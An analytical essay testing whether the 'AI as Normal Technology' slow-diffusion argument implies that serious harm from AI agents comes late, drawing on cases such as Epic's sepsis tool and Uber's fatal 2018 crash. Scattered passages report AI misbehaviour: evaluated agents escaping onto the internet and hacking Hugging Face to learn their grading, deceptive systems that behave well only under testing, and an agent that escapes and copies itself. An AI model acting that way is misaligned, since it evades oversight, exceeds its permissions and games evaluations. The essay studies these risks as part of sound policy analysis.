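# The slow-diffusion argument and the timing of harm from AI agents

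## What does the normal-technology view say about how AI spreads?

The slow-diffusion argument is the claim that artificial intelligence, like electricity, will take decades to transform society, because people and institutions change slowly however fast the technology improves. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Many readers infer from it that society has time before AI agents do serious harm. If most institutions adopt agents slowly, does harm from agents also come late?

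An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. For example, an agent could handle a complaint by reading it, looking up the order, issuing the refund and writing to the customer. A chatbot that only drafts a reply to the complaint is not an agent.

Suppose a company releases an agent that reads and answers email. The release is deployment, which means making a capability available for use. Deployment can be instant, since anyone with an account can switch the agent on the same day. Adoption is one person, team or firm deciding to use a technology, such as a dental practice letting the agent handle appointment requests. Diffusion is the process by which adoption rises across a society, including changes to work, organisations and law. Over ten years, say, most dental practices start using such agents,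 the receptionist's job changes, and regulators write rules on who may let software read patients' messages.

Three terms, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not use, make the question about harm easier to state precisely. A permissive deployer is a person or organisation that runs agents early, with broad permissions and little oversight, such as a shop owner who gives an email agent the password to the business bank account in its first week and never reads what it sends. Onset is the date of the first harm of a stated severity, such as the first theft of more than $1 million through an agent. Magnitude is the total harm over a stated period, counting both the number of incidents and their severity, so a thousand thefts of $10,000 count the same as ten thefts of $1 million. Harm with a late onset can have a larger magnitude than harm with an early one.

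### The stages

The normal-technology view, put forward by Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology which people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They offer the view as a description of present AI, a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is of the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

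The forecast depends on a distinction between stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption and diffusion follow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits the last part of the process into early adoption and adaptation. For each stage, he gives an example, a measure and the factors that slow it.

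| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
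| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high score on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, is therefore evidence about the first row only. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example that passing the bar exam is not the same as practising law.

The scheme adapts diffusion-of-innovations theory, as the authors acknowledge in a guide to the essay published in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. The theory has its roots in research on farming. In 1943 the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study, based on interviews with 259 Iowa farmers, of why farmers there had taken so long to plant hybrid seed corn. As Kent Beck retells it in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, they found groups with different incentives, from innovators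 to laggards, and adoption that followed an S-shaped curve over time. The first hybrid seed company dates from 1926, and by 1945 hybrids covered 90% of the Corn Belt. A better product thus took about twenty years to spread across a region of professionals who had good reason to want it, though the innovators adopted it long before the typical farmer.

The normal-technology view also draws on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* takes from him the idea of an "innovation fallacy", the mistake of judging a technology's economic effect by its inventions. The effect arrives only as one sector after another adopts the technology.

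### Why decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, where mistakes could do serious harm, safety concerns slow AI's spread more than anything else. Their main evidence concerns predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 47 applications, drawn from a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. One is COMPAS, a tool that informs decisions on whether to release a defendant before trial. Another helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these applications use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods such as random forests, which pool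 the votes of many decision trees, are rare, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, are absent. They attribute this to the difficulty of testing complex models, whose behaviour is harder to foresee under all the conditions of real use.

Their cautionary case is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the tool missed 1,709 of those cases, or two thirds, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting, while Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed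 antibiotics, so the model could have been developed using signs that clinicians had already spotted the sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. The two sides defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

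The sepsis case supports the slow-diffusion argument less than it seems to. Hundreds of US hospitals had already installed the tool by the time Wong and colleagues published their test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, identify the first version as a penalised logistic regression, which is closely related to the old methods that Narayanan and Kapoor found throughout their survey. It performed poorly partly because of its inputs. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the bad result. Epic's second version, a more complex model built from decision trees, came out in 2022 and was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. The long lag in the survey is therefore between the invention of a method and its use in consequential decisions. Once a big supplier put a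 finished product on sale, hospitals adopted it within a few years, many of them before it had been independently tested.

Safety also slows the improvement of products. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could extend each round of driving beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this for agents. Booking travel or answering customers is much less dangerous than driving, but errors do enough damage that a firm can't just let an agent learn from them on the job. Some of the expected slowness also depends on governments. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and to the EU AI Act, and they write of new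 consequential uses that "we can and must regulate them". Because this is a recommendation, the forecast for those uses is weaker wherever governments ignore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, outside safety-critical work, AI spreads only as fast as organisations can change. Their historical model is electrification, drawing on the economic historian Paul David's analysis. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were, in a phrase they quote, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who electrified saw no substantial gain in efficiency until they had redesigned whole factories around the production line. This required giving workers more autonomy and changing how firms hired and trained them, and firms could work out these arrangements only by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face the same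 obstacle. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it from documents, and each sector, sometimes each firm, may have to go through the learning separately. The 40 years refer to the delay in productivity gains, as the dynamos themselves were in place much earlier.

The remaining evidence is about how much people use AI rather than how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. But most used it infrequently, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a 40-hour week, that averages 12 to 84 minutes per worker.

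Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), the economists who ran the survey, drew a different conclusion from it. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they found that adoption at work had been as fast as that of the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, and that overall adoption had been faster than that of either the PC or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. They have a point, since only 9% of employed respondents used generative AI every working day. But estimates of the share of work hours spent using it are uncertain. A later version of the paper puts the range at 1% to 5%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 4.1% for the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, but that series uses the midpoint of a lower and an upper bound,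 so it is not directly comparable with the essay's range. The share is small in every version, but the two camps disagree about whether it is small for a technology two years old.

### Deployment is not diffusion

In the *AI as Normal Technology* guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. Deployment gives people access to a capability, while diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. The distinction is their answer to a common objection that software, unlike a dynamo, reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

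They apply the same test to a widely shared chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far faster than other famous services. They argue that the comparison is unfair because Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix required a subscription. Their deeper objection is to the time span. People who try a much-discussed app in its first weeks are curious early users, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganize their work around it. A year later, they say, ChatGPT had grown only from 100 million users to 200 million, a slowdown that happened after the period the chart covers.

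How people use a tool matters as much as how many people use it. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that figure includes the transcription of dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The "thinking" models also show that adoption can be fast. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-5, released in August 2025, dramatically increased the use of these models because it automatically chose the model for the user. Millions of people changed what they used without changing their habits or, in many cases, noticing. Some barriers to adoption thus come from product design, and a supplier can remove them in a single release, unlike the need to rewrite a hospital's procedures.

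Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that instant deployment has changed how people encounter new technology. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had time to learn. PCs were too expensive at first, so people practised at work or at a friend's house and had some training by the time they had a connection at home. With AI, everyone has to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion feel much faster but sped it up only slightly, because most people decide against it most of the time.

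Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's impact to be slow and gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they found it strange that readers disappointed by GPT-5 came over to their side. In May 2026, writing with three colleagues, they criticized Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. This doesn't weaken their forecast, but evidence from the later stages would: a steep rise in hours of use, or the rapid handover of consequential decisions. Their one reservation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. They doubt that it would remove the obstacles outside the technology, but they allow in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and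 that this is more likely if such a cycle begins.

The obstacles they list slow the productive use of AI within institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan base their forecast of slow change in the labour market on slow diffusion. They base their argument about deliberate misuse on other grounds, because an attacker doesn't have to reform an organisation before using AI.

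## How does slow diffusion become a claim about when agents cause harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor never argue in so many words that the first serious harm from AI agents will come late. A reader can assemble that argument from their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, mostly from Part I, on the speed of progress, and Part III, on risks. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. The risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it.
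2. Deployment in consequential work is slow.
3. An AI system gets consequential powers only after it has proved reliable in less critical work.
4. When a system fails in minor uses, people notice and correct the fault before the system moves on to major ones.
5. Serious harm from AI agents therefore comes late enough for society to prepare for it.

Step 3 is the access condition. For example, a hospital might let an agent book appointments. In the first month the agent double-books a clinic, so the hospital suspends it and the supplier fixes the fault. Two years later, after a clean record, the hospital lets the agent order routine blood tests, but is still far from letting it prescribe drugs. If every deployer behaved like this hospital, step 5 would be a reasonable conclusion. The essay has passages supporting each of steps 1 to 4, but each step depends on conditions that Narayanan and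 Kapoor defend only in part.

### What the premises depend on

Near the end of Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they see "both benefits and risks as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". A reader who combines this with their forecast of slow adoption will expect the risks to arrive slowly too.

This argument works only if little can go wrong before release, but companies also run agents while training and testing them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they paid too little attention to the risks of development and evaluation. They were responding to a series of incidents. In the best known, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. No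 customer had adopted these agents, so slow adoption could not have delayed the attack.

In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which can be instant, from diffusion, which is slow. If a risk arises as soon as people can use a capability, slow diffusion does not postpone it. The slow-diffusion argument therefore depends on risk growing with consequential use rather than mere availability. That is plausible for dosing errors in hospitals, but much less so for a capability that one buyer could use to do damage on the first day.

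TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes the guide's version of the claim and applies it to Mythos, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for public release. The article points out that Anthropic's account of the dangers rests on controlled experiments, not real-world deployment. This is a fair comment on the evidence, but an unreleased model has no record of real-world use, so the lack of one doesn't show how soon harm would follow a release.

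The premise that consequential deployment is slow is the best supported, since most of Part I is about it. Narayanan added a reason in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He said that a system can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks, "and that's what imposes the speed limit". Cotra asked whether more capable systems might carry over what they learn from areas where training data is easy to collect, which would reduce the practice they need on the job.

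The weak point here is the word "consequential". Narayanan and Kapoor sort uses by task, but the damage an agent can do also depends on its permissions. An agent that books flights is fairly harmless until its owner gives it the company credit card and full access to email. The slow spread of AI through medicine or driving would not delay harm from that agent.

Their example of how to regulate a new consequential use also fits badly with step 5. Regulation did arrive, as they say it can and must, but only after a market crash. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

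### The robot sent for paperclips

The access condition appears in Part III of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a thought experiment about misalignment. They use "misalignment" to mean AI acting against the intent of its developer or user. In the thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes that goal literally, gains control of the world's resources and turns them into paperclips, including the resources that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this misjudges how people deploy technology. They argue that nobody would let such a system make consequential decisions until it had performed reliably in less critical settings, and that a system without common sense would fail in those settings.

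Narayanan and Kapoor give a simpler example, in which someone asks a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the gradual granting of trust "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

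The example is convincing for a robot whose owner is watching. For the access condition to hold generally, someone must be able to withhold access and must do so until the system has a track record. Good behaviour in minor work must also predict good behaviour in major work, and the record must belong to the system now in use. A supplier can replace an agent's underlying model overnight, and people then trust the new model because of the old one's record. If the conclusion is about the first serious harm, the condition must also hold for every deployer whose agent could cause it, and critics attack the argument on this point.

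Organisations do not always behave this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor give some of the counterexamples themselves. A New York City chatbot told businesses to break the law, evidently because the city had not tested it properly. They also call many of the US Department of Government Efficiency's uses of AI dubious. Epic's sepsis tool, which many hospitals installed before any independent test, is another case. By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. The access condition describes careful practice well, but how many of the people who run agents are careful is an empirical question.

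### Do failures lead to correction?

Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise about correction with history, and the history is mixed. Their favourable example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly deployed its cars conservatively, Cruise was more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped to cause both failures. Correction did happen, but not always before serious harm. The Verge, in a headline they cite about Uber's exit, called the company's pursuit of self-driving cars "fraught and deadly".

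Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, their unfavourable case. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm, research on the question remains contested, and regulators have been slow to act.

Whether a failure gets corrected also depends on who bears the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, mining and steamboats. The losses from poor safety fell on workers and customers until regulation forced the companies to bear them. An agent that deletes its owner's files will probably get fixed, but one that sends a stranger's medical records to the wrong address may not, because the owner loses nothing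 and might never find out. They add that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists did not cover.

### Who draws the conclusion?

The legal scholar Paul Ohm comes close to step 5 in a June 2026 review for Jotwell. On his reading, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "much more innovation and diffusion will need to happen" before artificial general intelligence, or its accompanying risk of catastrophe, can arrive. He also takes them to say that trying to prevent those catastrophes now would be premature, though he adds that they object only to overly aggressive safety laws. The claim that prevention would be premature is hard to reconcile with Part IV of their essay, where they recommend early warning systems, reporting requirements and other measures before any harm occurs.

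Ohm's reading is understandable, because Narayanan has said something similar. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he listed predictions about AI, including mass unemployment and existential threats to humanity. He then said many bottlenecks stand between rising capability and "these impacts, both good and bad", and that the changes would take decades. But he also said this was especially true for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. That qualification fits productivity much better than theft or sabotage.

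In their longer writing on the subject, Narayanan and Kapoor keep the economic and safety arguments apart. Their economic argument in the AI as Normal Technology guide is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. Their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without first aligning it. Alignment changes the AI system itself so that it is less likely to act harmfully. Control adds safeguards around the system, such as monitoring, automatic shutdown when something goes wrong, and access to only the files a task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two sets of arguments "don't overlap much" and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

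A person can expect AI to take decades to transform the economy without knowing whether the controls on a particular agent work. The guide's summary says that the long chain between capability and impact gives people "many points of leverage", so they need not worry as much about the speed of development. But each of these opportunities to intervene may last ten years or a week.

*AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, comes closest to rejecting step 5. It distinguishes capability, meaning the tasks a system can do correctly, from power, meaning its ability to change its environment. It argues that people decide how much power to grant, and that businesses have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight. Yet it allows that recursive self-improvement, if possible, might bring "some discontinuities in impact, even if widespread diffusion will be slower". On this account,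 some sudden effects could arrive before most of society has adopted the technology that causes them.

Their confidence in control has since fallen. In September 2025 they wrote that control did not even seem particularly hard. A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they said that controlling agents was not a solved problem, though they were cautiously optimistic that control could keep pace with capabilities given the right investment and policy. This change doesn't affect their forecast of slow diffusion, but it makes the forecast a poorer substitute for a safety argument.

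### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Slow diffusion does most to prevent accidents, in which a well-meaning deployer's system malfunctions. If a hospital has not let an agent prescribe drugs, the agent cannot cause a prescribing accident there. When the hospital does give the agent more powers, the access condition and the correction of early faults should make accidents rarer. All the argument's premises are at least plausible for institutions that stand to lose from an accident.

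Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why their optimism about accidents might be wrong. Competition could push companies to deploy AI with inadequate oversight. A deployer could also be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would do little to make up for the harm, for example if an agent that controls almost every consumer device caused a catastrophic loss of data. Adoption might also move faster than regulators, although in April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their essay is no basis for predicting when an agent connected to weapons might do harm.

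The access condition does not apply to misuse. A criminal who wants an agent to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, needs no institution to grant him access, and his victims need not have adopted AI. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore base their case about misuse on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's ability to build resilience. Attackers do have to wait until someone makes a capable model available, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, partly because companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

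Their main answer to misuse is downstream defence, and they use phishing to explain why. An attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes each a personal message and then exploits the accounts of those who fall for it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, since only the attacker's own software connects the steps. Protection therefore has to come from email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and trained staff. These defences can reduce the damage from an attack whenever it comes, but they are not a reason to expect it to come later.

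Some kinds of misuse may still be slow to develop. A bioterrorist needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information. In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech, and that their main obstacle is making money from a break-in rather than breaking in. But both points are about how difficult the crime is, and the second is about typical criminals. The history of the internet suggests that unusual attackers act earlier than the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a brief period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites and search engines.

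Narayanan and Kapoor place the primary defence against misalignment downstream too, but the five-step argument has to rely on the access condition and on correction. A literal-minded robot fails early and visibly, so its owners can deal with it. A deceptive system would behave well during testing and cause harm only after it had acquired enough power, so there would be no minor failure to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem, because AI also helps to detect deception, defenders can examine a system's internal workings, and downstream defences remain if detection fails. If they are right, society is safe from such a system because the defences work, however quickly AI is adopted.

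They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. This argument is about whether the harm will happen, and it has no bearing on when.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the most awkward case for the five-step argument. They write that even a relatively inconspicuous deployer might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself, with catastrophic results. They classify this as a misalignment risk and postpone it to that part of the essay, where the primary defence they offer is hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. This would give some protection against an escaped agent regardless of who had released it. Their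 argument that organisations grant power gradually helps much less, because an obscure deployer who loses control of an agent may well have given it too much power too soon.

### A weak version and a strong version

Step 5 can mean either that widespread harm comes late (the weak version) or that the first serious harm comes late (the strong version). Many years might pass, for example, before agents make dangerous errors in thousands of hospitals, because thousands of hospitals would first have to give them dangerous powers. But a single clinic could give an agent those powers next month. If the agent then seriously harmed a patient, the strong version would be false, though the weak one could still be true.

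The texts support the weak version for accidents in institutions that adopt AI cautiously, but not for every kind of harm. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that the evidence, though uncertain, warrants urgent action.

The texts offer little support for the strong version. It would require the access condition to hold without exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor present that condition as a feature of how organisations adopt technology, and their forecasts as a median outcome. In September 2026 they defend a "continuity hypothesis". They argue that the behaviour of rogue agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is a claim about order, that visible minor failures come before serious ones.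 If the hypothesis is correct, society gets a warning of unspecified length. They do not assume that companies will act on the warning, and call that an open question and a test of their framework.

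## Do the most permissive adopters decide when harm begins?

The access condition describes how careful organisations hand out power. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they are "only looking at the most conservative actors", when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. The AI Futures Project is a group of AI forecasters best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent.

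The complaint concerns the survey of prediction tools such as Epic's sepsis model. To adopt one, a hospital's medical director had to sit through long meetings, pay the supplier millions of dollars, hire experts to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and send the doctors for training. Even the boldest hospital was probably fairly careful. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion needs only a phone. The AI Futures Project therefore regards the survey as outdated, a product of the 2010s, when prediction was one of the few jobs for which AI seemed useful. The criticism is reasonable, because a survey of institutional purchases can't show how quickly individuals start using AI on their own.

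### Use without permission

The AI Futures Project's first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Its developer released an update that, according to the AI Futures Project, had not been tested, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The developers had told Grok to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking whether it would take the instruction too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor expect early tests to catch this kind of over-literal obedience.

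The Grok case is good evidence that a large company will sometimes skip those tests, but weaker evidence about agents, because the harm came from what Grok wrote. A chatbot that posts abuse has no access to anyone's bank account, and its owner can switch it off the same day.

The evidence about professionals is about how many of them use AI. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A member of the group who practises medicine near San Francisco finds the first figure believable. He and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether the chatbot sees any red flags. The public mostly learns of lawyers' use when one of them cites a case that the chatbot made up. In a Stack Overflow survey, 62% of programmers already used AI to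 help them code, and another 14% planned to start soon.

In a footnote, the group mentions a study claiming that AI makes programmers slower, and argues that this would strengthen its case. If people adopt a tool this quickly even when it doesn't help them, they are not waiting for proof that it works. That is a problem for the access condition, which assumes that people trust a tool only after it has performed well.

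The tariff story is the most consequential example and the least certain. On the day in April 2025 when AI 2027 appeared, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to calculate each country's tariff rate. The method made little sense, but four of the most popular models produced it when people asked them how to set tariffs. The administration denied using AI and would not say who had done the calculation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the denial but argues that hardly anyone found the story implausible. This evidence is too weak to count the tariffs as harm done by AI. The example is more useful as an argument against measuring AI's importance by hours of use, because a staff member could have got the tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

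Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their AI as Normal Technology guide that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions, so a large share of users is weak evidence of danger. In the American Medical Association survey, for instance, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this a sensible use, because an unreliable tool can still help a doctor spot errors. A doctor who let ChatGPT make the decision would also have to contend with malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation.

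The 76% and 12% figures come from different surveys and probably count different things. "Clinical decision-making" could cover anything from checking a drug interaction to choosing a treatment. Neither figure shows how many doctors acted on a chatbot's answer without checking it, which is the number that matters most for harm. The reply is convincing about the typical doctor but doesn't rule out careless ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that the guardrails prevent widespread irresponsible use.

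### Two claims about bold adopters

If three of a city's 300 law firms give agents free rein, average adoption barely changes. Those three set the pace for the other firms only if the others follow. The competition claim is that they will, because bold adopters gain an advantage and cautious rivals must copy them or lose business. The sufficiency claim is that one of the three firms could do serious harm even if no other firm copied it. The AI Futures Project writes mostly about how fast people adopt AI. Both claims need further premises to show that harm would follow.

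The competition claim holds only if cautious firms copy the careless firms' habits as well as their tools. A law firm can give every lawyer a chatbot and still check every citation. If the other 297 firms drop their checks, many more clients are exposed to mistakes, so the total harm grows. The date of the first serious harm changes much less, because the three firms were running agents carelessly before anyone followed them.

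The sufficiency claim doesn't require other adopters to follow, but it does require an agent with access to something valuable, such as a client's money. The agent must then make a serious mistake, or someone must misuse it. Defences such as the bank's fraud checks must fail, and the loss must reach the stated severity before anyone stops the agent. Adopting early does not by itself meet any of these conditions. For example, a doctor who tried ChatGPT in its first week but verified every answer adopted it early without deploying it permissively.

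The two camps also measure different things. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the reply to them by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, mostly talks past them, including on the speed of diffusion. Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the moment when AI actually does half of them. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines to differences in what people are forecasting, which may be a technical capability, its deployment or the transformation of society. They add that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share definitions and data. The first serious harm is another thing to forecast,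 and it could come long before AI does half of all knowledge work.

### Does competition reward carelessness?

Steve Newman describes the competition claim in *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary of the normal-technology view that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft. He suspects that people who expect rapid change would point to nimble startups, countries with little regulation and companies that disregard the rules "the way Uber disregarded taxi laws". These early adopters might outcompete more conservative organisations. Newman raises this as a possible counter-argument and gives no example of it happening with AI.

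Narayanan and Kapoor take this possibility seriously. They define the danger of an AI arms race as riskier actors outcompeting safer ones. Requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes would remove most of the benefit of automation, so they expect such oversight either to become a formality or to lose out to less safe alternatives. They prefer control that takes less human effort, such as monitoring that brings in a person only when the system behaves unexpectedly.

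Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, backed by regulation, to do much to deter the use of poorly controlled AI, because it will make too many errors to be worth using. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other, because accidents mainly hurt the country that permits them. They compare this with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, and a public backlash severely held back nuclear power in many places.

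The comparison works for an AI system that runs a country's own hospitals, but less well for an agent with internet access, which can do damage abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor leave cyberattacks on foreign countries out of this part of their argument because they count such attacks as misuse.

Newman reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will stay cautious, keep humans in the loop and maintain other safety measures. If most people choose caution, the total harm will be smaller, but avoiding the first serious harm requires caution from everyone in a position to cause it.

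### Uber and Cruise

We can test both claims against Narayanan and Kapoor's own case study of self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, outlasted the more reckless Cruise and Uber, so bold companies in this industry did not force a cautious rival to copy them. But the case study covers only four companies, and the outcome for one of them, Tesla, was still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Tesla as aggressive and note that critics often accuse it of using its customers as beta testers. In April 2025 it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they could not yet tell how much its attitude to safety would hurt the company.

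Harm began, however, while Uber was still testing its vehicles. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its automated driving system was active. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report (NTSB, 2019), a human operator had been in charge of the vehicle for about 19 minutes. The investigation focused on the inadequate safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit and on the need for rules to manage the risk of testing such vehicles on public roads. Uber gave up its self-driving business in December 2020, more than two and a half years after the death.

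IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane, and in another case the safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Investigators asked whether Arizona's transport and public safety departments had sought information from the companies to monitor their safety, and learned that nobody had collected any. Small failures came before the serious one, as the slow-diffusion argument implies, but they didn't lead to enough correction to prevent it.

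Uber had only 40 self-driving cars in Tempe, according to IEEE Spectrum. The technology had scarcely begun to diffuse in the United States when one of them hit and killed a pedestrian. Waymo's caution may well have prevented deaths in its own tests, but it didn't protect pedestrians from Uber's cars.

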